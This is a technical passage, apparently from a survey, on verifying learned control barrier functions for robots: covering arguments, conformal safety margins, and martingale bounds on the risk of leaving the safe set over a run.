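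*Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gradient during training and allows for continuous random noise, which adds a term to the barrier condition. Where ĥ curves downward, like the top of a hill, random pushes in opposite directions lower it on average, so the added term depends on its curvature, which is described by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). The covering argument then needs three limits, one for the network, one for its gradient (the Jacobian) and one for the Hessian term.

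The designer chooses all three limits before training. The network is guaranteed to respect each limit if a corresponding matrix, built from the weights, has no negative eigenvalues. The training loss includes a penalty that grows without bound as an eigenvalue approaches zero, which keeps the eigenvalues positive. Training succeeds only if the sampled conditions hold with a margin of at least L·r, and no separate verification step follows. Here L combines the three limits with a constant for the dynamics.

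Both experiments used a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons:

| System | Covering distance r | L | Required margin L·r | Margin achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, 2 dimensions | 0.00016 | 2.4 | 0.000384 | 0.00042 |
| Mobile robot avoiding a pedestrian, 3 dimensions | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04002 |

The grid formula gives about 48 million points to cover the pendulum's state space at this distance and about 42 million to cover the robot's. The robot's margin is only 0.05% larger than required, so even a slight underestimate of L would invalidate the proof.

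For the robot, Tayal and colleagues report that their barrier certifies 77.6% of the state space as safe, compared with 11.8% for a baseline method. The region labelled safe before training makes up about 44% of the state space, so the baseline certifies less than half of that region. Limits on the network's slope and curvature therefore need not make the certified region small, at least in three dimensions.

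The claim of safety is less well supported here than in the noise-free case. The paper uses a lemma from earlier work to conclude that the averaged condition keeps the system inside the safe set. But the condition restricts only the average change of ĥ, and in these examples the noise can push a state near the boundary across it within any short interval. The covering argument can show that the averaged condition holds everywhere, but finding the probability of leaving the safe set requires a separate calculation.

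### Fewer points away from the boundary

Deep inside the safe set, a controller has more freedom, and the test states can be farther apart. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this to reduce the number of samples. They test the barrier condition at the sample points with one value, κ, and prove it everywhere for a smaller value, κ′. At a sample where ĥ is large, the weaker condition leaves an extra margin of (κ − κ′)·ĥ. The permitted covering distance becomes

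r ≤ (η + (κ − κ′)·ĥ) / (L_h·(L_f + κ′)).

One method divides the safe set into bands by the value of ĥ and uses the smallest ĥ in each band to set that band's sampling density. If the designer needs only forward invariance, κ′ can be zero, which allows the widest spacing between samples.

The example is a two-dimensional system that must stay in a ring around a central obstacle. Its barrier is a network with two layers of ten neurons, and a second small network chooses the input. For η = 0.01, κ = 0.8 and κ′ = 0.6, the formula gives a covering distance of about 0.003 near the boundary and up to about 0.06 in the deepest part of the safe set. Uniform sampling would need 2,788,210 points, while sampling in 32 bands would need 273,676. With κ′ = 0.2, the bands reduce the number from 2,064,837 to 111,581. Verification took between 6 and 15 seconds on a laptop. Even with the bands, certification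 at κ′ = 0.6 used more than 13 times as many states as the 20,000 used for training.

The method reduces the number of points by a factor of 10 to 18 in two dimensions. It does not remove the exponential growth, and the paper does not demonstrate the method on any larger system.

### When the guarantee becomes probabilistic

If the designer knows an upper bound on L and has covered the region, the covering argument gives a deterministic guarantee that involves neither ε nor β. The guarantee becomes probabilistic only if the designer estimates L or the coverage from data.

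Random coverage is easier to quantify. Suppose N uniformly drawn states all pass with margin η. By the held-out formula, with confidence 1 − β, the states that lack this margin make up less than a fraction ε of the region. If ε is small enough, they cannot fill a ball of radius r, so every state has a neighbour within r that passes with the margin. The Lipschitz limit then implies that the condition itself holds everywhere. This guarantee still holds only with confidence 1 − β, but if it does, the probability of a violation at a new state is zero rather than up to ε.

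Mulagaleti and Del Prete derive a bound of this kind, but their formula uses the volume of a full ball, which is too large near the edge of a region, where part of the ball lies outside. If every state below 0.1 in the interval from 0 to 1 lacks the margin, the largest ball inside the failing part has radius 0.05, yet the state 0 is 0.1 away from the nearest state that passes. At a corner of an n-dimensional cube, only 1/2ⁿ of the ball lies inside the region, so the correction multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ. For the unit cube with L = 1, η = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the corrected count is 7,037 samples in two dimensions and about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ in six, which are about 31 and 45 times the grid counts.

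Estimating L is riskier. For systems with an optimisation-based controller, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest drawing many pairs of states and taking the largest observed ratio of output change to input change. They state that this gives a lower bound on L_f, but the proof needs an upper bound. Randomly drawn pairs are usually far apart, which hides steep but narrow changes. If q drops by 0.05 over a distance of 0.05 and then stays level, its slope during the drop is 1, but two states on either side of the drop and a distance of 1 apart give a ratio of only 0.05. Without a further assumption about how slopes are distributed, no number of pairs gives a confidence level. The two constants in their numerical example are estimates, so its certificate is only as reliable as those estimates.

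### Checking regions instead of points

A computer can also bound the barrier condition over a whole region at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). Within each simplex, its algorithm encloses every neuron's activation function between two straight lines, then carries these lines through the layers to get linear lower and upper bounds on ĥ. The same approach, with an additional step for products, gives linear bounds on the gradient. For the dynamics, the algorithm uses a first-order approximation with a proven error bound.

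Combining these bounds gives a linear function that never exceeds the left-hand side of the barrier condition. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so evaluating it at the corners gives a lower bound for every state inside. If the smallest value is non-negative, the whole simplex satisfies the condition. If the upper bound shows that a state with ĥ ≥ 0 violates the condition, the algorithm has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and repeats the check on each half.

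Vertovec and colleagues certified all six of their test networks completely, in 1.66 seconds to about 36 minutes each, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The fastest case required 1,432 regions and the slowest about three million. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas. dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two networks that theirs certified in 1.66 and 5.83 seconds, and it timed out on two more, including the largest. There is no dReal result for the other two.

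Region-based verification improves on a uniform covering by using local information. With a single global L, the steepest place in the state space sets the sampling density everywhere. Linear bounds reflect the slope inside each simplex, and the algorithm splits regions only where the bounds are inconclusive, mostly where ĥ or the barrier condition is close to zero. This is the better choice for a low-dimensional system with known equations. It leaves no states uncovered, so a PAC statement about the barrier condition is unnecessary. The method still scales poorly with dimension, since halving every side of a twelve-dimensional region produces 4,096 pieces. The cell-by-cell proof by Kong and colleagues has the same problem.

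Checking regions or grid points does not protect against a wrong model, such as one that leaves out the robot's heavy payload. Lindemann and colleagues extend the covering argument to model error by assuming known limits on the errors in the dynamics and in the state estimate. Their barrier condition must hold for every system and every state consistent with those limits. They tested the approach in a driving simulator with camera images. For the braking robot, an error limit of 0.4 m/s² would cover the heavy payload. If the designer derives that limit from a finite set of measurements, the guarantee again holds only with some probability.

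## How is approximation error turned into a safety margin?

So far, the engineer has checked whether ĥ satisfies the barrier condition without comparing ĥ with the true barrier h. If the two never differ by more than e, the engineer can count a state as safe only when ĥ − e is non-negative. This fixed margin covers the error however long the robot runs. The method works only if the controller can always satisfy the barrier condition for ĥ − e, and a small e does not ensure that.

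### A constant margin

Suppose |ĥ(x) − h(x)| ≤ e at every state. Wherever ĥ(x) ≥ e,

h(x) ≥ ĥ(x) − e ≥ 0,

so the set where ĥ ≥ e lies inside the true safe set. When ĥ was 0.05 m too high, the braking robot's filter accepted a distance of 0.50 m at 1 m/s. Requiring ĥ ≥ 0.05 restores the correct distance of 0.55 m. But the engineer doesn't know the sign of the error. If ĥ is 0.05 m too low, the same rule demands 0.65 m, which is 0.10 m more than necessary. In general, the rule excludes no state where h is 2e or more.

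Now let the filter enforce the barrier condition on ĥ − e. If the model is exact and some permitted input satisfies the condition wherever ĥ ≥ e, the usual proof gives

ĥ(xₖ) − e ≥ κᵏ·(ĥ(x₀) − e) ≥ 0,

and therefore h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step k. The error does not build up because the filter evaluates ĥ afresh at each state, and each evaluation is off by at most e regardless of the earlier ones.

In terms of ĥ, the condition is ĥ(next state) ≥ κ·ĥ(x) + (1 − κ)e. With κ = 0.95 and e = 0.05 m, this is only 0.0025 m stricter per step than the ordinary condition.

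### When no input meets the condition

The proof assumes that a suitable input exists for ĥ − e. It is tempting to infer this from the fact that h is a valid barrier, but the inference fails. Take an input that satisfies the condition for h. Then

ĥ(next state) ≥ h(next state) − e ≥ κ·h(x) − e ≥ κ·ĥ(x) − (1 + κ)e.

The errors at the present and next states can add up, so the input may miss the condition for ĥ by as much as (1 + κ)e. For ĥ − e, the shortfall can reach 2e. If no other input meets the condition, the filter has no solution.

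A designer might add a slack variable and tolerate a shortfall of (1 + κ)e at every step. Repeating the inequality shows that ĥ can then sink towards

−(1 + κ)e/(1 − κ).

Each step, the condition moves a negative value back towards zero by a fraction 1 − κ of its size, so the value can fall only until this recovery equals the tolerated loss. That limit is −39e for κ = 0.95, −9e for κ = 0.8 and −e for κ = 0. With e = 1 cm and κ = 0.95, the relaxed filter permits states with ĥ near −0.39 m, from which the robot cannot stop before it touches the person. Starting from ĥ = 0, about half of the drop to this limit can happen in the first 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at a step of 0.1 s.

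These limits are the worst case that the relaxed filter allows. If the controller happened to apply an input valid for h at every step, h would stay non-negative and ĥ would never fall below −e. But the filter uses only ĥ, so it cannot identify those inputs.

One remedy is to choose a barrier h that can meet its condition with a margin of 2e. If some input always achieves h(next state) ≥ κ·h(x) + 2e, the same input satisfies the condition for ĥ − e. The stopping-distance barrier has some margin because it assumes braking at 1.6 m/s² and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s, a step of full braking raises h by 0.0225 m, which covers an e of about 1.1 cm. At 0.16 m/s, the gain at the boundary is only 0.002 m, which covers an e of 1 mm. Alternatively, the engineer can test the condition for ĥ − e directly, using held-out states, a covering or region-based verification.

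### Small errors with steep slopes

In continuous time, the filter uses the gradient of ĥ, and bounding the error in ĥ does not bound the error in its gradient. For example, adding e·sin(ωx) to a function changes its value by at most e but its slope by up to eω, which grows without limit as ω increases.

Suppose the learned braking barrier is off by a ripple in the distance d, with amplitude e = 1 cm and frequency ω = 200 per metre, so its crests are about 3 cm apart. The true slope with respect to d is 1, but the learned slope swings between −1 and 3. Near the boundary, the filter requires a braking rate of a times the learned slope. With a = 2 m/s², it requires 6 m/s² at some distances, three times the brakes' maximum. At other distances, it lets the robot accelerate towards the person at 2 m/s².

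A discrete-time filter compares values and needs no gradient, but it has the same problem when the steps are short, because h changes less per step while the error e stays the same. If the designer cuts the step from 0.1 s to 0.01 s and keeps the same decay per second, κ rises from 0.95 to about 0.995, and the lower limit on the slow sinking of h drops from −39e to about −390e.

Smoothness can restore a bound on the slope error. Suppose the slope of the gap ĥ − h changes by at most M per unit of distance. A gap with slope s then needs a distance of at least s/M to level off, and over that distance it rises by at least s²/(2M). If the region is large enough to contain that distance, s is at most 2√(eM), because the gap can't rise by more than 2e. With e = 1 cm and M = 1 per metre, the slope error is at most 0.2. Training can limit how fast the slope of ĥ changes, as Tayal, Zhang and colleagues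 did with their Hessian bound, but the designer has to assume a similar limit for h.

### Replacing e with a measured quantile

For most robots, e is unknown because finding it would require knowing h at every state. Conformal prediction replaces e with a quantile of errors measured on held-out data.

Suppose the engineer can determine h at 1,000 held-out states, for example by long simulations. The error at each state is ĥ(x) − h(x), which is positive where ĥ is too optimistic. The engineer sorts the errors and sets the margin q to the 991st smallest, so that a new error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. The error at a new state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is at most q is at least 991/1,001, just over 99%. The 990th smallest would guarantee only 98.9%. The bound holds for any network and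 any shape of error distribution.

The 99% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the coverage from any one sample may be higher or lower. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact distribution of the coverage, a result it takes from Vladimir Vovk. With 1,000 errors and a 1% target, the distribution is Beta(991, 10). Its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, and for roughly 46% of calibration samples, more than 1% of new errors exceed the margin. For a PAC guarantee with β = 10⁻⁶, the same 1,000 errors give ε ≈ 3.2%, while 100,000 errors give ε ≈ 1.2%.

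A quantile is also weaker than a worst-case e because it doesn't limit the size of the errors above q, so ĥ could be wrong by a metre at some of those states. As in the scenario approach, the percentage applies to the whole sampled region. If errors exceed q in 1% of the region and the set where ĥ ≥ q fills a fifth of it, up to 5% of that set could be unsafe.

The assumption that new states resemble the held-out ones is less likely to hold once a controller uses ĥ, because a planner can take a shortcut through states that ĥ wrongly classifies as safe. The assumption is even harder to defend when the data are the movements of a person who reacts to the robot.

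### Measuring violations and retraining

CP-NCBF avoids the need to know h by calibrating the violations of the barrier's own conditions. At a sampled state, its score is the largest of three violations:

- the amount by which ĥ is negative at a state labelled safe,
- the amount by which ĥ is positive at a state labelled unsafe (plus a small constant that makes the inequality strict),
- the amount by which the controller's input misses the continuous-time barrier condition.

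The third violation contains the gradient of ĥ, so a ripple like the one above raises the score. The method takes the conformal quantile q of the scores. If q is positive, it retrains the network and requires every condition to hold with a margin of q.

Subtracting q from ĥ would not work here. It would reduce violations at the unsafe states but worsen them at the safe states. It would also make the barrier condition harder to meet, because the gradient stays the same while the permitted rate of decrease shrinks.

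According to the paper's description, training and calibration alternate until q is no longer positive or the method reaches a maximum number of rounds. The pseudocode, however, retrains the network once and returns it without calibrating it again. A quantile measured on the old network gives no guarantee for the new one, so the final network needs its own calibration on fresh states. If q is then zero or less, only a few of the N states violated any condition, and the guarantee is the same as that of a held-out test that permits a few failures.

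Tayal and colleagues tested CP-NCBF in simulation on a ground vehicle (three state dimensions), an aerial vehicle (six) and a four-legged robot avoiding a moving obstacle (eight). Training used 20,000 points for each vehicle and 50,000 for the legged robot. They compared it with the Lipschitz-based method that Tayal, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, which needed 54 million points for the ground vehicle and was intractable for the other two systems. On the ground vehicle, CP-NCBF at the 99.9% level also certified a larger safe region than the Lipschitz-based method. A network trained without either correction classified part of the unsafe set as safe.

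CP-NCBF uses 2,700 times fewer points than the covering proof, but its guarantee is weaker. The covering proof applies to every state, whereas CP-NCBF at 99.9% may leave out a thousandth of the sampled region. For the ground vehicle, the unsafe square around the obstacle makes up 1% of the state space. If the calibration states are sampled uniformly, violations could fill a tenth of that square without breaking the guarantee. The paper reports that the observed safety rates closely match the theoretical levels, but those levels are proportions of states, and the theorem can't be used to predict how many runs will be safe.

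Taking the largest of three violations also mixes different units, since ĥ may be in metres while its rate of change is in metres per second. One badly violated condition sets the margin for all three. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, calibrate each condition separately, dividing the error target by three, and train on expert demonstrations. They compared their method with a fixed-margin barrier on a vehicle that moves forward and steers:

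| Training samples | Safety rate, calibrated margins | Safety rate, fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Calibration helped most when data were scarce. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margin was slightly better. The paper says the rates come from 100 simulated trajectories, but 100 trajectories cannot give a rate of 98.8%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On a second system, a point that had to stay in a safe region, the fixed-margin barrier trained on 390 samples failed at every trajectory radius tested, while the calibrated one was safe up to a radius of 1.1.

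### Shifting a learned value

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the calibrated error from the network's output. The network approximates the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. For each state, that solution gives the smallest clearance along the best possible run. Training reduces how much the network violates the equation at sampled states, so it needs no grid or safe labels. The network also takes a decay rate γ as an input, so the operator can change γ without retraining. A larger γ lets the robot use up its clearance faster.

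Kim and colleagues first compared the network with a grid solution for a car with three state dimensions. Of the states that either method classified as safe, the network wrongly included 1.8% to 2.5% and wrongly excluded 0.2% to 0.6%. The main test had nine dimensions, the positions and headings of three cars that must avoid each other, which made a grid solution infeasible. They instead simulated runs from three million starting states and compared the smallest clearance in each run with the network's prediction. They used a quantile of the differences as the shift δ, so the shifted network classifies a state as safe only if its original output exceeds δ. They chose quantile levels between 98.5% and 99.5% so that a few outliers would not shrink the safe set too much.

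In the calibration runs, the cars followed the learned safe policy, which always picks the input that looks safest. Kim and colleagues also tested the networks inside a safety filter, as they are meant to be used, and compared them with a neural barrier trained by the method of Dawson, Qin and colleagues. The table gives percentages of all runs for γ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Network, used in the filter | Starting state called safe, run collided | Starting state called unsafe, run was safe |
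|---|---|---|
| Neural barrier | 28.4, 28.2, 30.8 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.6 |
| Reachability network | 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reachability network, shifted | 0, 0, 0 | 6.8, 12.0, 16.0 |

The shift eliminated all observed collisions from approved starting states, but the network then rejected up to 16% of starting states that turned out to be safe. These false rejections increase with γ because more aggressive control needs a larger δ for the same assurance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 runs per setting. If so, observing no collisions establishes with 95% confidence only that the true collision rate is below about 0.6%.

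The calibration doesn't cover the filter. Without the shift, the network approved no starting states that led to a collision under the learned safe policy, but up to 2.2% under the filter. The calibration runs were therefore easier than the runs with the filter. The shift was large enough to cover the difference in this test, but the conformal argument doesn't explain why, because it applies only when new cases resemble the calibration cases. The shift also leaves the learned gradient unchanged, so it doesn't correct any errors there.

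Kim and colleagues also drove three small wheeled robots for five minutes per setting. They say that their network "on average" caused 5.5 times fewer collisions and reached 1.9 times as many goals as the neural barrier. Those ratios match only the results at γ = 1, where their network had 0.8 collisions per minute inside the training region and reached 30.6 goals, compared with 4.4 and 16.0 for the neural barrier. At γ = 0, their network had no collisions in that region, compared with 1.4 per minute for the neural barrier, but it reached fewer goals (12.6 against 14.0). The paper lists the hardware results under the unshifted network's name, so they probably don't test the calibrated margin.

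### Margins that grow away from the data

A conformal margin is the same at every state, even one far from any training example. If h and ĥ both have Lipschitz constant L, a margin can instead depend on the distance r to the nearest training state. Moving that far changes each function by at most L·r, so

|ĥ(x) − h(x)| ≤ 2L·r + (error at the training state).

For the braking robot, L is about 1.41. The first term is 0.028 m at a distance of 0.01 from the nearest training state, and 0.28 m at a distance of 0.1. The bound is deterministic and holds at every state. But in 14 dimensions almost every state is far from the data, so the bound has the same problem of exponential growth as the covering argument.

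*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) derives a tighter error bound for networks in which dense layers with limited Lipschitz constants feed a layer of splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The pieces meet at points chosen from the training data, where the error can be measured. Classical interpolation theory bounds the error between those points.

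The guarantee requires a valid upper bound on the true function's Lipschitz constant, and in practice Ataei and colleagues estimate the constant from training data. They tested what happens when the estimate is too low, using 10·cos(x) with added noise as the true function:

| Share of the estimated constant used | True value outside the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 |
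| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 |

The paper attributes the remaining 1.5% to the noise. The most reliable bound was about 15 times the network's typical error of 0.58, and nearly as large as the function's amplitude of 10. Used as a barrier margin, it would exclude almost the whole safe set.

If the margin u(x) varies with the state, the filter must enforce the barrier condition on ĥ − u, which falls as the robot moves away from the data even if ĥ stays constant. This keeps the robot near familiar states but uses up braking capacity. With the simple formula, u has a Lipschitz constant of up to 2L, so ĥ − u can be three times as steep as ĥ.

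Ataei and colleagues applied their bound to the error of a learned model of how other agents move, not to a learned barrier. In their control experiment, a safety filter with a known barrier takes the resulting error limit as given. They report that the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. The extended covering argument of Lindemann and colleagues also takes its error limits as given. Such theorems are sound if the limits are true, but the designer must find those limits. If the designer supplies a 99% conformal quantile in place of a worst-case limit, the theorem covers only runs in which the error stays below the quantile at every state the robot visits.

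## How does risk at one step become risk over a whole run?

A robot that runs its controller 50 times a second takes 1,000 control steps in 20 seconds, so a small risk at each step can become a large one over the run. The exit probability is the chance that the barrier function h falls below zero at some point within K steps. Several inequalities bound this probability, and those that give smaller bounds generally require more knowledge of what pushes h down.

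### Adding up the risks

If the chance of a failure at each step is at most p, the chance of at least one failure in K steps is at most K·p. This is the union bound, and it holds however the steps depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. With p = 10⁻⁵, a run of 1,000 steps fails with probability at most 1%. An hour at 50 steps per second has 180,000 steps, so the bound is 1.8, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

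The violation level ε from a PAC test cannot simply replace p, because the robot's states during a run follow a different distribution from the test states. In the earlier braking example, K·ε for a ten-step approach would be 1%, yet the robot landed in the faulty patch every time.

The substitution works if the two distributions are close enough. If, at every step, the robot is at most C times as likely as a test state to be in any given region, then p is at most C·ε and the risk over the run is at most K·C·ε. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps with C = 10, ε must be 10⁻⁶, which requires 13.8 million clean test states at β = 10⁻⁶. The engineer also has to justify the value of C, which depends on the controller.

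### Letting the noise cancel

The union bound ignores the fact that random pushes in opposite directions cancel. To use it, suppose the controller keeps the average next value of h at or above the present value:

E[h(xₖ₊₁) | past] ≥ h(xₖ).

Here E[· | past] is the average over the next disturbance, given everything so far. This is the barrier condition on average, with κ = 1. The shortfall ξₖ is the amount by which h at step k falls below its expected value, so it is negative when h turns out higher than expected. Shortfalls average zero given the past. Since h starts at h₀, it can become negative only if the shortfalls up to some step add up to more than h₀.

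Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the state at each step and L the Lipschitz constant of h, so that a typical shortfall is at most about Lσ. The Hoeffding-type bound needs a limit on how often shortfalls are much larger than that. For every positive number θ,

E[exp(θξₖ) | past] ≤ exp(θ²L²σ²/2).

This is true if no shortfall exceeds Lσ in size, and also if the noise is Gaussian. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

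- Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k shortfalls. The quantity Zₖ = exp(θSₖ − kθ²L²σ²/2) starts at 1 and does not grow on average.
- A non-negative quantity of this kind reaches a level A with probability at most 1/A. This is Ville's inequality, and Kong and colleagues' certificates rest on the same fact.
- If h becomes negative within K steps, Sₖ exceeds h₀ at that moment, so Zₖ is at least exp(θh₀ − Kθ²L²σ²/2).
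- The exit probability is therefore at most the reciprocal of that number, which is smallest at θ = h₀/(KL²σ²).

The result is

exit probability ≤ exp(−h₀²/(2KL²σ²)).

The total noise after K steps is typically about √K·Lσ, so a run four times as long accumulates only twice as much noise. The bound depends on the ratio of the starting margin h₀ to this amount.

The noise values in this worked example come from *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026), which simulates a unicycle, a wheeled robot that drives forward and turns, with a step of 0.02 s. The noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.0006 m in each position coordinate and 0.001 rad in the heading, which combine to σ ≈ 0.0013. The learned barrier has L = 1. The exit probabilities below for this noise are not in the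 paper, but come from putting its values into the formulas with h₀ = 0.5 and K = 1,000.

The total noise over the run is about 0.041, a twelfth of the margin, and the Hoeffding-type bound is about 3 × 10⁻³². But this bound assumes the noise is Gaussian. If the engineer knows only that the network's output lies between −1 and 1, a single shortfall could be as large as 2, and replacing Lσ with 2 raises the bound to 0.99997.

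### Using the variance as well

Freedman's inequality, published in 1975, combines a hard limit on the shortfalls with a limit on their variance. Cosner and colleagues apply it to barrier functions. Their theorem has three assumptions, which must hold at every step:

- The barrier condition holds on average: E[h(xₖ₊₁) | past] ≥ κ·h(xₖ).
- No shortfall exceeds δ.
- The variance of the next value of h, given the past, is at most s².

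If the noise adds directly to the state, s = Lσ is a valid choice. If the size of the disturbance also never exceeds d_max, the paper shows that δ = 2L·d_max and s = L·d_max are enough, so both can be computed from d_max and an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The bound is

exit probability ≤ F(m, V) = eᵐ · (V/(m + V))^(m + V),

where m = κᴷh₀/δ is the discounted starting margin and V = Ks²/δ² is the total variance, both in units of the largest shortfall.

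The proof turns the barrier into a quantity that measures lost margin. Define

Wₖ = (κᴷh₀ − κᴷ⁻ᵏh(xₖ))/δ.

At the start W₀ = 0. Dividing by δ ensures that no shortfall counts for more than 1. The factor κᴷ⁻ᵏ compensates for the decay that the barrier condition permits, so W does not rise on average:

E[Wₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (κᴷh₀ − κᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹·κ·h(xₖ))/δ = Wₖ.

Such a process is a supermartingale. W can also fall predictably, for instance when the robot brakes hard and h rises. These falls improve safety, but Freedman's inequality would count them as variation, which would weaken the result. Cosner and colleagues therefore add them back to get a process M that contains only the unpredictable changes. M is never below W, none of its steps exceeds 1, and the variances of those steps add up to at most V.

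If h(xₖ) is negative at some step, Wₖ exceeds κᴷh₀/δ = m, and so does Mₖ. An exit therefore requires M to reach m within K steps, and by Freedman's inequality the probability of this is at most F(m, V).

Freedman's inequality comes from the same exponential argument as the Hoeffding-type bound, but with a different estimate for one step. If a shortfall never exceeds 1, the average of e^(θξ) is at most exp((e^θ − 1 − θ) × variance). Choosing θ = ln(1 + m/V) then gives the formula for F.

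For the unicycle with κ = 1 and δ = 2, m is 0.25, V is 0.00043 and the bound is about 0.26. That is much better than 0.99997, but a guarantee that allows a 26% risk is still useless for a robot near people. Cosner and colleagues mention a sharper inequality as an alternative, which Fan, Grama and Liu (2011) prove under the same assumptions in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*. Over 1,000 steps, it lowers the bound by only about 0.00001.

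No inequality could give a much tighter bound from this information alone. A disturbance that almost always has no effect, but lowers h by just over 0.5 about seven times in a million steps, has the same variance as the unicycle's noise and stays within the limit of 2. Over 1,000 steps, it would have about a 0.7% chance of causing an exit. To get a bound below that, the engineer has to rule out such rare large shocks.

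### Comparison with older bounds

Earlier work on barriers for random systems mostly applied Ville's inequality to h directly. If h never exceeds a maximum B, the exit probability is at most

1 − κᴷh₀/B.

The noise does not appear in this formula. A robot that starts where h is half its maximum gets a failure bound of at least 50%, even if the noise is negligible. The formula is also unusable when h has no maximum, as when h is the distance to an obstacle.

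Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight as Ville's when κᴷh₀·δ ≥ Ks² and κᴷh₀ ≤ B − δ/0.386. In one of their comparisons, B = 10, K = 100 and δ = 1. For κᴷh₀ = 5 and s = 0.2, both conditions hold, and Freedman's bound is 0.10, compared with 0.50 for Ville's. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The second condition does not hold for the unicycle, but Freedman's bound is still lower, at 0.26 compared with 0.50 from Ville's inequality with B = 1.

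The paper also compares its theorem with a worst-case analysis, which assumes the largest shortfall δ at every step. That analysis guarantees only that h stays above −δ/(1 − κ), or −100 for κ = 0.99 and δ = 1. The test system multiplies the state by 0.99 at each step and adds a random disturbance between −1 and 1. If it starts at zero, the worst case after 100 steps is about −63. When the disturbance has a variance of 1/3, Freedman's inequality limits the chance of falling below −40 within those steps to about 0.3%. The paper gives 1/3 as the limit on the standard deviation, but this is probably a slip, because its uniform disturbance has a variance of 1/3. In 1,000 simulated runs for each of three disturbance distributions, the observed frequencies stayed below the bound, often by a wide margin.

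A second example is a simplified walking robot that takes three steps a second and must get around a circular obstacle. Its barrier is the distance to the obstacle, so Ville's inequality does not apply. Cosner and colleagues ran 5,000 trials and found that the theoretical bound rises smoothly as the disturbances grow, whereas the worst-case analysis gives only the earliest step at which a collision is possible.

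### A cutoff in place of a hard limit

Gaussian noise has no hard limit, and the limit of 2 for the unicycle comes only from the range of the network's output. A shortfall of 2 would be about 1,500 standard deviations. Kaypak and colleagues replace the hard limit with a cutoff c that the engineer chooses freely. Let ζ(c) be an upper limit on the probability that a shortfall exceeds c at a given step. Their bound is

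exit probability ≤ F(κᴷh₀/c, s²S_K/c²) + K·ζ(c).

The first term is Freedman's bound with c in place of δ. The second is a union bound on the rare steps at which the shortfall exceeds the cutoff. S_K replaces the K in Cosner and colleagues' variance term. It is the sum 1 + κ² + κ⁴ + …, with K terms, so it equals K when κ = 1 and is less than K for smaller κ, because the discount makes early noise count for less.

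The proof uses the same process M but a different inequality, which Fan and colleagues attribute to Courbot. For Gaussian noise, Kaypak and colleagues show that ζ(c) = exp(−c²/(2s²)) is a valid choice. The table gives the formula's values for the unicycle with κ = 1.

| Cutoff c | Freedman term | K·ζ(c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
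| 0.0126 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 (hard limit) | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

A low cutoff leaves too many steps above it, and a high one weakens the Freedman term. Every cutoff gives a valid bound, so the engineer can choose the one with the smallest total.

Even the best total is far above the 3 × 10⁻³² of the Hoeffding-type bound. The simpler formula is therefore tighter for Gaussian noise, because it uses the shape of the distribution directly. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that using such properties more directly can give tighter bounds. Their theorem is more useful for noise with heavier tails, for which the Hoeffding-type estimate fails. If the variance is the same but the chance of a shortfall above c falls only as exp(−c/s), the theorem still gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at c = 0.04.

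These tiny numbers don't describe a real robot, because they are valid only if the noise model holds many standard deviations from the mean. If a wheel slips badly or a sensor drops out once in a million steps, the union bound adds 10⁻³ over the run, which dominates all the other terms.

### What κ does to a long run

The results so far assume κ = 1, but Kaypak and colleagues use κ = 0.95 in their experiments. Over 1,000 steps, κᴷ is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the margin of 0.5 shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻²³ in the formula. Both theorems then give a bound of almost 1, whatever the cutoff. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the best cutoff already gives a bound of 0.83.

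A sharper proof would not help, because the barrier condition itself permits this much risk. Suppose that, apart from the noise, h falls by 5% at each step, the most the condition allows. After 100 steps, the expected value of h is 0.003 and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.0042, so h is negative with a probability of about 24%. Over the remaining 900 steps, the system is practically certain to leave the safe set.

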